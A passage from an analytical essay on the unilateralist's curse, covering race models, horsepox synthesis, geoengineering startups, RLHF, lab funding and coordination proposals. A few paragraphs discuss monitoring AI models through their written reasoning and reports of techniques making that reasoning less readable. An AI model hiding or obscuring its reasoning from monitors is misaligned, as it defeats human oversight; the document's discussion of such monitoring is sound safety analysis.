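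Combining estimates with a prior can also change which option ranks first. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45, so the box labelled 50 holds the most. A funder comparing one well-understood research programme with nine speculative paradigms is in much the same position, and the most exciting of the nine may well be worth less than the familiar programme.

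Choosing a prior is much harder for paradigms than for boxes of coins. There are few past paradigms to compare with, and people disagree about whether those did more good than harm. If new paradigms were somewhat harmful on average, with a mean true value of −0.5 instead of zero, an estimate of +1 would be worth only +0.25 before the funder adjusted for its peers.

A funder should also give less weight to other funders' decisions not to back a paradigm than a lab gives to a rival's refusal. A funder that can afford one paradigm in six must turn down five, including some it may think well of. Turning a paradigm down shows that the funder preferred another, which is much weaker evidence than a judgement that the paradigm would do harm.

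### The belief that rivals would do it worse

The fifth lab may also want to go ahead because it thinks it would handle the new paradigm more safely than its rivals. This breaks the model's assumption that it does not matter who acts. The argument can support building and running a system, but not publishing a recipe that careless labs could also use.

The value of going ahead then has two parts: what the paradigm would be worth if a typical lab developed it, and what this lab's own care would add. The other labs' refusals are evidence about the first part but little evidence about the second. If the first part has an expected value of −0.54, the lab's care would have to add more than 0.54 to justify the project. The lab has to judge its own care without much help, and it could be wrong, since every lab could believe that it was more careful than the rest but they could not all be right.

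In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan shows how much this belief can matter in a race. He finds such reasoning in public statements by the heads of several leading AI companies. His model has two players, either of whom could be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player wins a prize worth V and, in the simplest version, the second gets nothing. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe causes each player a loss of D.

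Payoff to the first player = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Payoff to the second player = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe would harm both players equally, so it does not affect a player's choice between going first and going second. Each will try to go first whenever V is greater than I / π, no matter how large D is. With a cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of safety, the prize only has to exceed 12.5, whether the catastrophe would do 50 or 5,000 in damage. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

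Now suppose one player thinks its own deployment would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the smallest prize for which this player would go first is

V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

If the player puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, a catastrophic loss of 50 lowers the required prize from 12.5 to 6.25. With a loss of 100, the required prize is zero, so the player would deploy first even if success were worth nothing to it. Tan calls the extra incentive, D(π_self − π_rival), the "saviour premium".

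### Where the race differs from the curse

Tan writes that his formula for this threshold "formalizes" the unilateralist's curse. In both cases a well-intentioned actor may take a step that leaves everyone worse off, but nothing in his formula selects the highest of several mistaken estimates.

Unlike the curse, going first in Tan's model does not depend on error. Five labs that knew the true value of a harmful method would all withhold it, and the curse would disappear. A player in Tan's model could be exactly right about both probabilities and still go first. If the rival is certain to deploy with a 70 per cent chance of safety, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent, so by that measure it benefits the public. The motives also differ, since Tan's players want the prize and count only their own losses, while actors under the curse care about everyone.

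His result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player waits. The model can be extended by letting r stand for the chance that it does, and by assuming that if neither deploys, both get zero. The required prize becomes

V = [I + (1 − π_self)D − r(1 − π_rival)D] / π_self

The table uses the same figures as before, with a deployment cost of 10 and chances of safety of 80 and 70 per cent.

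| Chance that the rival deploys if the lab waits | Required prize, D = 0 | Required prize, D = 50 | Required prize, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| One half | 12.5 | 15.6 | 18.75 |
| None | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

A worse catastrophe makes the player readier to act if the rival is certain to deploy, as Tan finds, but more cautious if the rival will never deploy. With these figures, the effect reverses when the rival has a two-thirds chance of deploying. The bottom row is closest to the situation behind the unilateralist's curse, in which holding back prevents the initiative. A lab that thinks the stakes oblige it to go first therefore needs good evidence about what its rival will do, as well as about its own safety.

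Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each side in a potential race can influence whether the other races. They criticise the usual argument for racing, in which both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. If they are right, r depends partly on what the lab itself does. A lab that hurries because it fears its rival may frighten the rival into hurrying too, and then take the rival's haste as proof that it was right.

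Tan replies in effect that the race has already begun. He describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race at all. In that model, a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable, because neither side gains by racing while the other holds back. In Tan's own model, the race is under way and each player expects the other to accelerate. Which model is more realistic depends partly on timing, and a lab may be able to find out by checking how far its rivals have got.

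Something like the unilateralist's curse could still arise in a race with more players. Suppose five labs each have a 70 per cent chance of deploying safely, but each makes its own error-prone estimate of how it compares with the others. With the costs used above and a catastrophe costing 50, a lab that correctly saw itself as no safer than its rivals would need a prize of about 14.3. A lab that put its own chance of safety at 80 per cent would need only 6.25. The lab with the highest opinion of its own precautions would therefore tend to deploy first, and a larger group would be more likely to include a lab that overrated itself. Tan describes a similar case when he notes that the most worried actors may hurry even though their own safety work is inadequate, but his equations include only two players and no errors. He considers a race with more players only to argue that the catastrophe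 would still cancel out.

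## Recorded decisions by researchers, funders and firms

Actors seldom publish estimates as clear as those in the models, so outsiders must infer from the record whether a decision resulted from the curse, self-interest or a race. It helps to ask in each case who else could have taken the step, what informed peers thought of it at the time, whether the actor's motive was safety, whether one act was enough to bring about the result, and what followed. Criticism after a step is weaker evidence of the curse than earlier refusals to take it, because the critics may never have been able to take it themselves.

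People also tend to write about actions that caused controversy. They rarely record actions that everyone quietly decided against, or that one actor took alone and others generally approved of, so a handful of well-known cases cannot show how common the curse is.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since its eradication in 1980, only two official repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have kept the virus. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, built a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial firm for about $100,000 (Michigan Public, 2018). Horsepox does not infect people, but a method for assembling it could also help someone assemble smallpox. *PLOS ONE* published the method in January 2018.

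Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they made horsepox virus partly to test it as a possibly safer smallpox vaccine, because historical and genetic evidence suggested that the original vaccines might have come from horses. Making the virus from scratch also gave them "commercial freedom to operate". Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to sell the vaccine, helped pay for the work. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for such a vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

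Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, which funded the synthesis, told NPR that he would not have been interested in it if he had known that a natural sample was available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one and has since said that it would have shared it, according to *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018). By Lederman's account, a single enquiry might therefore have stopped the project. He also admitted that the team had thought success so unlikely that it perhaps spent less time considering the implications than people might expect.

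Experts disagreed about how much harm the method could do. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks it removed obstacles for any group determined to make smallpox. He quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who found steps in the paper that he would not have known how to carry out. Other virologists saw no major technical advance. Noyce and Evans reply that talented scientists could already have worked from earlier publications, while people without advanced training and good facilities could not follow their paper. The dispute is largely about how many people could follow a published method but not devise one. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, expected such experiments to stay difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some malicious actors. *The evolution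 of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a later history, describes the protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out.

The researchers obtained their university's approvals and a legal review, had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper, and informed the World Health Organization (WHO) of their research interests. But Inglesby points out that the WHO committee that controls smallpox research did not hear of the work until it was complete, although Evans was a member. He adds that biosafety reviews mainly guard against infections in and around the laboratory, whereas the danger here came from the information. Evans himself thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of his work. An actor can therefore comply with every rule and still decide alone if no rule requires anyone to weigh the risk in question.

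The synthesis and the publication were separate initiatives, and the publication is a much stronger example of the curse. Other laboratories could probably have built the virus, but there is no record of any that considered doing so and declined out of caution. Before publication, however, several people in science and public health wrote to the publisher to recommend against it. The publisher replied that its internal committee had reviewed the paper, and published it. Inglesby argues that testing the vaccine never required publishing the method, so the vaccine's benefits hardly count in favour of publication. He also describes the mechanism of the curse without naming it when he says that many journals might reject a dangerous paper, but "it only requires one willing publication to publish it". The letter writers had no journal of their own, so they do not quite correspond to the four labs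 that withhold a method, but they gave their warnings before the decision was made.

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether synthesising the virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that everyone ought to leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1 per cent chance of pursuing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent.

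As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the method to make smallpox, but this proves little because the risk was always small in any one year. The work also did some good, as the US government and the companies that sell synthetic DNA began to consider stronger screening of orders. Inglesby does not accept this as a defence, because the wish to prove that a danger exists could justify creating almost any danger. Koblentz had warned in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) that the work brought the world a step closer to the return of smallpox as a threat. By 2020 Tonix had also synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and nobody seemed to care, according to the headline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). The second synthesis met far less resistance than the first, an effect that a decision about one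 paper can easily overlook.

### Cooling the planet privately

A real case resembling the sulphate example in the original paper has since occurred. Make Sunsets, an American company that Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded in 2022, uses balloons to release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. It sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimates of the effect. Its founders began in Mexico without asking the government. In January 2023, the government announced that it would prohibit such experiments and complained that nobody had given notice or sought consent.

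A single balloon can break the taboo, but it is far too small to cool the planet. Cohen's hostile commentary, *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, cites Washington Post figures that put the company's releases in one year at just over 240 pounds, when a noticeable effect would take millions of tons. That is about one eight-millionth of even one million tons. The direct benefit and harm are both close to zero, so almost all of the initiative's true value lies in its influence on other people. It might make geoengineering seem normal or provoke governments into banning useful research. By the time of the Post's report, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida had banned the practice, and legislators had proposed bans in 34 other states, at the federal level and in Mexico.

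Make Sunsets is still operating on a small scale. According to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), it had $527,318 in cash at the start of December 2026 and took in $10,328 in November from customers including 36 new ones. It had reported its first profitable month in October. Song moved to an advisory role in February, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has taken an interest in the company. Its low revenue suggests that conviction plays a large part in keeping it going, but it also has venture capital investors and makes its money from the activity its critics object to.

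Stardust Solutions is a larger and more cautious venture. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million. It is developing its own reflective particles and the means to spread and monitor them, and hopes to have governments as customers. One of the founders, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now". He fears that governments might decide in ten years that they need the technology and find that nobody has finished the research.

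This argument is serious and resembles the fifth lab's view that the world needs something nobody else will provide. Not all critics oppose research. Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University thinks Stardust is moving far too fast and objects to its secrecy about its materials, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). In March 2026, IO+ reported that Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April. In September, Green Prophet still described the company as working towards an aircraft-based system.

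Academic groups had held back from outdoor tests, but their restraint doesn't clearly show that they thought the tests were too risky. The organisers of SCoPEx abandoned their experiment in Sweden in 2021 after opposition from the Indigenous Saami people and others, and residents' anger soon ended a 2024 test in Alameda, California. A company that goes ahead where these groups stopped may be more optimistic about the science, or it may only be less exposed to public pressure.

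A single actor also probably could not carry out the full initiative. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature, which is more reassuring than Armstrong's guess about what cities could afford. The particles fall out of the stratosphere, so someone would have to keep replacing them, which would give other countries time to object. If the programme had run for decades, stopping it would be dangerous because the warming it had masked would return quickly.

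Stardust says that governments should decide whether to deploy, and if it keeps to this, it will not be the deciding actor. But a finished system that any government could buy would increase the number of governments able to act alone, which raises N in the model even if Stardust never releases any particles itself. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. If so, a race may be a greater danger than the curse, because governments that want an advantage over each other do not share a goal.

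### Learning from human ratings

The best-documented argument in AI is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that relies on human ratings. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In 2023, soon after the success of ChatGPT, he publicly explained why he still thought the work had been worthwhile.

He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder problems of alignment until someone has tried the basic solutions and seen where they fail. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also rely on learning from people's evaluations. As for the harm, he thought that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' profits at the time, that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that safety research accounts for a small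 part of overall progress. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed about almost every step. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and thought the product had done as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well. He accepted that an extra $10 billion was plausible once it was clear that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. Even so, Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, between 2 and 16 times as long.

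Microsoft soon released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and it behaved erratically. Habryka took it to be a system trained without RLHF and saw this as evidence that RLHF was what made such a product sellable. Other participants thought Microsoft had simply trained its system badly.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what would have happened without Christiano's work on RLHF. Christiano said that John Schulman, who led the team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have pursued RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that the work would speed up commercial AI. He wanted examples of teams at other organisations that Christiano had not influenced. This matters for the unilateralist's curse because people who would have taken the step later are not independent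 actors if they were following the same reasoning, and one person's restraint could then have had more effect than it seemed.

Habryka also noticed that when defenders of the work described its benefits, they claimed it would not happen soon without them, but when they discussed its harms, they claimed it would happen anyway. Christiano answered that RLHF was bound to come eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem sooner, before RLHF had much commercial importance. This is consistent as long as the early years were worth more to safety than to industry. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on the models of the time. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers would therefore have lost less by waiting than he had thought.

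As Christiano expected, RLHF has since become a standard part of training leading systems. This supports his claim that developers would want it, but cannot show how long they would have taken to develop it without him.

### Agents that reason in words

Later in 2023 Christiano applied similar reasoning to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he described them as an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. If an agent divides its work into parts that people can understand, its developers can follow what it is doing and reach a given level of ability with a weaker and probably less deceptive model.

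He tried to estimate the harm from faster progress. His best guess was that speeding up AI by a day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, because investors would already have picked the easiest improvements. He thought a day when AI is very powerful might be worth twice as much for safety as a day now, in which case the later half day would exactly offset the day lost. But he considered any later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable, which puts the net result anywhere between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8. He was therefore ambivalent about improving agents, and said he would hesitate to speed them up deliberately. He argued with much more confidence for publishing information about what agents could and could not do, and guessed that the benefits of this were five to ten times the harms.

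Christiano also considered whether he was entitled to act on his own estimate. He wrote that small groups should not act unilaterally against the consensus about risk, but that he believed most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing such information. He said he would become more sceptical of sharing it if he learned that a majority of some relevant community was opposed. His approach is close to the imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose, and it has the same weakness, since he was guessing at the result. Still, he said publicly what would change his mind, which few actors do.

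Habryka thought sharing the information was probably good overall, but he doubted that agents would stay easy to understand. He expected developers to train them end to end in complicated environments, rewarding success at the whole task, and considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. He also predicted that a model's written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to how it reached its answers. A commenter later called this prediction largely falsified, because models were still bad at reasoning through several steps without writing them down. Habryka replied that strange things were already appearing in the written reasoning of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

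Both were partly right. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, as Habryka expected, but those agents still do much of their reasoning in words. The safety argument therefore depended on how developers would later build agents, which a researcher who publishes an improvement cannot control.

ARC Evals, the organisation whose work Christiano was defending, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It published a report on agents built from leading models but withheld transcripts and the details of the agents. Its *Managing risks of our own work* explains that it wanted to improve public understanding of dangerous abilities and advance the science of testing for them. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more. The partial release left it the option of publishing the rest later.

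### A grant for a seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) sets out the reasons in unusual detail. The grant would give Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and comparatively little from the money. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would quite probably be extremely important and have more influence than groups that studied risk without building leading systems.

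OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support. This made the initiative much broader, because most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it no longer saw a clear disagreement.

The grant differed from the standard model of the curse in several ways. OpenAI had other substantial funding, so it would have carried on without the grant. Open Philanthropy could review the arrangement each year and decline to renew it. It also consulted others, including safety organisations, AI labs and its own technical advisers. Those organisations' advice is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the grant followed or went against it.

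The advisers were also not very independent. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. People this closely connected may give honest and expert advice, but they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Later assessments of the grant are divided. The forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes an interview in which Karnofsky said the board seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He also acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI has been bad for the world. Even if they are right, the grant may have been worthwhile, since its value depends only on the difference the money and the board seat made. Critics reply that the funder paid a high price for one seat and gave credibility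 to a company that was speeding up AI. Settling this would require knowing what OpenAI's board would have done without Karnofsky.

### Two answers to the same worry

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Each has since founded an organisation to develop a kind of AI that he considers safer than today's language models, but their proposals are nearly opposite. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI described earlier, which would answer questions without having goals of its own. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start a company developing what he calls world models, which learn to predict how the world will change in response to an action.

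LeCun wants such a system to have explicit objectives, including guardrails that its designers build in. It would use its world model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the ones that best met those objectives. He argues that this would make it easier to control than a language model, which produces one word after another with no such constraint on the result. Bengio worries about this combination of intelligence, action and goals, because a capable planner might pursue a badly specified objective in ways its designers did not foresee. LeCun has long considered such fears exaggerated.

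The two therefore disagree about whether giving a system goals makes it safer or more dangerous. Each might assign the other's proposal a low or even negative s, the safety gained by adoption, in the formula for the value of advancing a paradigm. When two of the field's most experienced researchers disagree about the sign of s, estimates across the field must vary widely, which makes the curse worse. Their motives also differ. LeCun's main complaint about language models is that they will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his company needs customers, while LawZero's stated purpose is safety.

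Neither programme is an example of the curse so far, because both depend on other people adopting the idea and both founders can still change course. That would change if one founder obtained a working method for making systems much more capable and had to decide whether to publish it over the other's objections.

### Telling the causes apart

The table classes the cases by the evidence that survives about them.

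| Case | Peers' judgement before the step | Was one act enough? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making horsepox | None on record | Yes | Unclear, with safety and commercial motives mixed |
| Publishing the horsepox method | Letters advising against it | Yes | The closest to the curse |
| Make Sunsets' balloons | Others stopped similar tests, often under public pressure | To set a precedent, but not to cool the planet | Unclear, with conviction and business mixed |
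| Stardust's programme | Critics object to its speed and secrecy | No | Mainly commercial interest, with a risk of a race between states |
| RLHF | Divided, mostly in private conversations | Probably not for long | Unclear |
| The OpenAI grant | The funder consulted others, but their advice is not public | No | Unclear |
| LawZero and LeCun's company | Each founder doubts the other's approach | No | Wide disagreement, but no curse so far |

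The horsepox publication is the only case in which the deciding actor is known to have overridden advance warnings from informed people, and even there a company hoped to profit from the research. In the cases marked as unclear, a record of what the actor's peers had said beforehand would help more than further hindsight. Open Philanthropy came closest to leaving such a record. Its account lists the kinds of organisation it spoke to and the personal ties of its advisers, but not how many of those organisations favoured the grant. With that number, later readers could have told whether Open Philanthropy was acting alone.

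## Deciding together

An actor that consults its peers, as Open Philanthropy did, still needs a way to turn their answers into a decision. The actors can share their evidence, average their estimates or vote. All three methods do much better than the naive rule if the actors' errors are mostly independent.

### Evidence, averages and votes

Sharing evidence can reduce error the most, because it shows the actors how much of their evidence they already had in common. Suppose each of five labs has seen the same public test of a new method and has also run a private test. Each of the six tests has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and each lab averages the two results it knows. One lab's error then has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the labs average their five estimates, the standard deviation falls to 0.55, but the public test makes up half of the result although it is only one of six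 tests. If they instead share all six results and weight them equally, the standard deviation falls to 0.41.

Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of sharing as a first defence against the curse. If the actors still disagree afterwards, they need a rule for combining their judgements.

An average reflects the size of each estimate, which makes it accurate when everyone is honest but easy for a dishonest participant to manipulate. In the first example of the five labs, the average estimate was −1. If the fifth lab had claimed +6 instead of +0.3, the average would have risen to just above zero, and the labs would have released a harmful method. A vote would still have gone four to one against release.

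A vote counts only whether each estimate is positive. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, a vote in effect uses the middle estimate, so one extreme view has little influence. But it also ignores extreme views that are right. If three labs put a method's value at +0.1 and two put it at −3, release wins by three votes to two, although the average estimate is −1.14.

The table compares the rules for five labs whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how much of the benefit of perfect knowledge each rule achieves, assuming the true values of new methods follow the same bell curve around zero as in Bostrom and colleagues' worked example.

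| Rule for five labs | Chance of release, true value −1 | Chance of release, true value +0.5 | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 58% | 99.7% | 53% |
| One designated lab decides | 16% | 69% | 71% |
| Each lab uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 78% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 83% | 88% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 87% | 91% |

Every rule that prevents bad releases also blocks some good ones. The naive rule almost never rejects a method with a true value of +0.5, while a vote rejects 17 per cent of such methods and an average rejects 13 per cent. Preventing bad releases is usually worth this loss. But the five labs would do better with the naive rule than by voting if methods worth +0.5 were more than about six times as common as methods worth −1. Requiring four votes out of five would cut the chance of a wrong release to 0.3 per cent, but it would also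 reject nearly half of the methods worth +0.5.

Labs that pool their estimates should stop using the private threshold. They need it only when the most optimistic lab decides, and an average gives every lab's estimate equal weight. If the five labs applied the private threshold of 1.13 to their average, they would release a method worth +0.5 only 8 per cent of the time.

Voting does even better in the game with fifteen scientists, where a majority makes the wrong choice about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one designated scientist and 30 per cent in equilibrium. All the signals in that game are equally strong, so counting them loses no information.

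These figures get much worse if the actors share errors. If half the variance of the five labs' errors comes from a common source, the labs wrongly approve the harmful method about 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent when they average their estimates, and about 11 per cent instead of 3 when they vote. An actor choosing whom to consult should therefore look for people who learned about the subject in different ways, even if some know a little less.

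### Who should have a vote

The simplest electorate is everyone who could undertake the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues note that this group is often fairly easy to identify. But a real vote among its members, like an imagined one, would leave out opponents who couldn't undertake the initiative themselves.

The effect can be large. Suppose a method has a true value of −1, and labs develop it only if their estimate is above −1. Half of all labs will have estimates that high. A vote among five such labs would approve release 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for five labs chosen regardless of their estimates. If the labs averaged their estimates instead, the figures would be about 22 per cent and 1 per cent. Selection affects averaging more because all five estimates are now too high. A lab that wants an accurate answer should therefore ask people who looked at the method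 and gave it up.

A wider vote could include everyone competent to judge the initiative, or everyone it would affect. The people affected may outnumber the actors by millions, and they may accept the labs' forecast but dislike the predicted outcome. Including them would then change whose idea of the common good the decision follows. That may be morally right even if it does not make anyone's estimate more accurate.

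The same question has come up about the speed of AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A group of only leading labs might sincerely support limits that also protect their lead.

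A group may also have reason to exclude some actors from a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it alone gives up none of its independence. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept the result.

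In the model, excluding a fifth nation that always follows its own estimate doesn't change the outcome. If that nation favours the project, it goes ahead regardless of the vote, and if it opposes the project, three of the other four must vote in favour whether or not it takes part. With or without its vote, the chance that somebody carries out a project with a true value of −1 is 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five accept the result. The fifth nation's evidence could still be useful, so the others might listen to it without giving it a vote.

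### Procedures that scientists have tried

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

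The moratorium asked scientists to wait for a joint decision, and the wait lasted less than a year. Scientists who respected the pause could expect to resume their work under rules that their colleagues also followed. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that a field can keep to a short pause, but much weaker evidence that it could keep to a permanent ban.

The scientists at Asilomar also worked by consensus, which can expose a group to spoiling. They still reached agreement in 1975, but spoiling might have prevented it if the participants had been rival companies with a lot to gain or lose from the wording.

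The journals that agreed in 2003 to screen papers for dangerous information made a weaker commitment, since they did not promise to reject any paper or to follow one another's decisions. One version of their statement was titled "Uncensored Exchange of Scientific Results", so restricting publication was evidently not their only concern.

The horsepox paper appeared despite an internal review and outside warnings, which shows that such screening may achieve little. A review ensures that somebody considers the danger, but one publisher still makes the decision.

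Scientists have started much earlier with mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which might then cause severe infections and spread through the environment.

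In December 2024, 38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They estimated that the ability to create it was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes how several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risks. Their opposition is stronger evidence than criticism from outsiders, because people who have worked towards a goal are more likely to overrate its benefits than its dangers.

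The warning has prompted a lot of activity. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, describes a 2026 warning from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers and a strategy that the research organisation RAND proposed in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it. Proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and refusing to fund work aimed at creating a mirror organism, while allowing research on useful mirror molecules.

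However, the call is not binding. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though nearly all the experts agree. Nobody is able to create it yet, so the agreement has not faced a real test. The experts could also all be making the same mistake, since no one has observed such an organism. British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but also be less able to infect ordinary cells.

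AI researchers could copy the timing. Before a new paradigm works, its supporters have less money and reputation tied up in it, and they can discuss the conditions for publishing it without having a recipe to reveal. Both advantages are gone once the fifth lab has a working method.

### What AI developers have agreed or proposed

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a possible trigger. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has continued to compete with the other leading labs. The clause mainly concerns who builds AGI and how much labs race. It would affect the choice of paradigm only if OpenAI joined a project that used a different one.

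*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint 2025 paper by researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is more relevant to paradigms. It observes that many current models write out their reasoning in words, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions, and it asks developers to consider how their design decisions might affect that chance. This norm favours systems that reason in readable language over those that reason in long strings of numbers.

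Labs were free to ignore the paper's recommendation. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) drew attention in *Red Alert* to a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. If the report is right, OpenAI, whose researchers helped write the norm, was already exploring a departure from it. If one lab gained a large advantage from unreadable reasoning, the others could come under pressure to follow.

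Most of the other proposals from 2026 concern speed. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not commit any company to slow down, but it shows each employee that many others share the concern. One signatory, John Schulman, said he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

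In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it.

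Embedded evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep, because a lab is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. But the commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have let evaluators in without giving them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A new paradigm is the kind of secret a lab would want to protect.

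In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation on 30 November, including independent testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop its successor. The principles would also let regulators block a model that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days and postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

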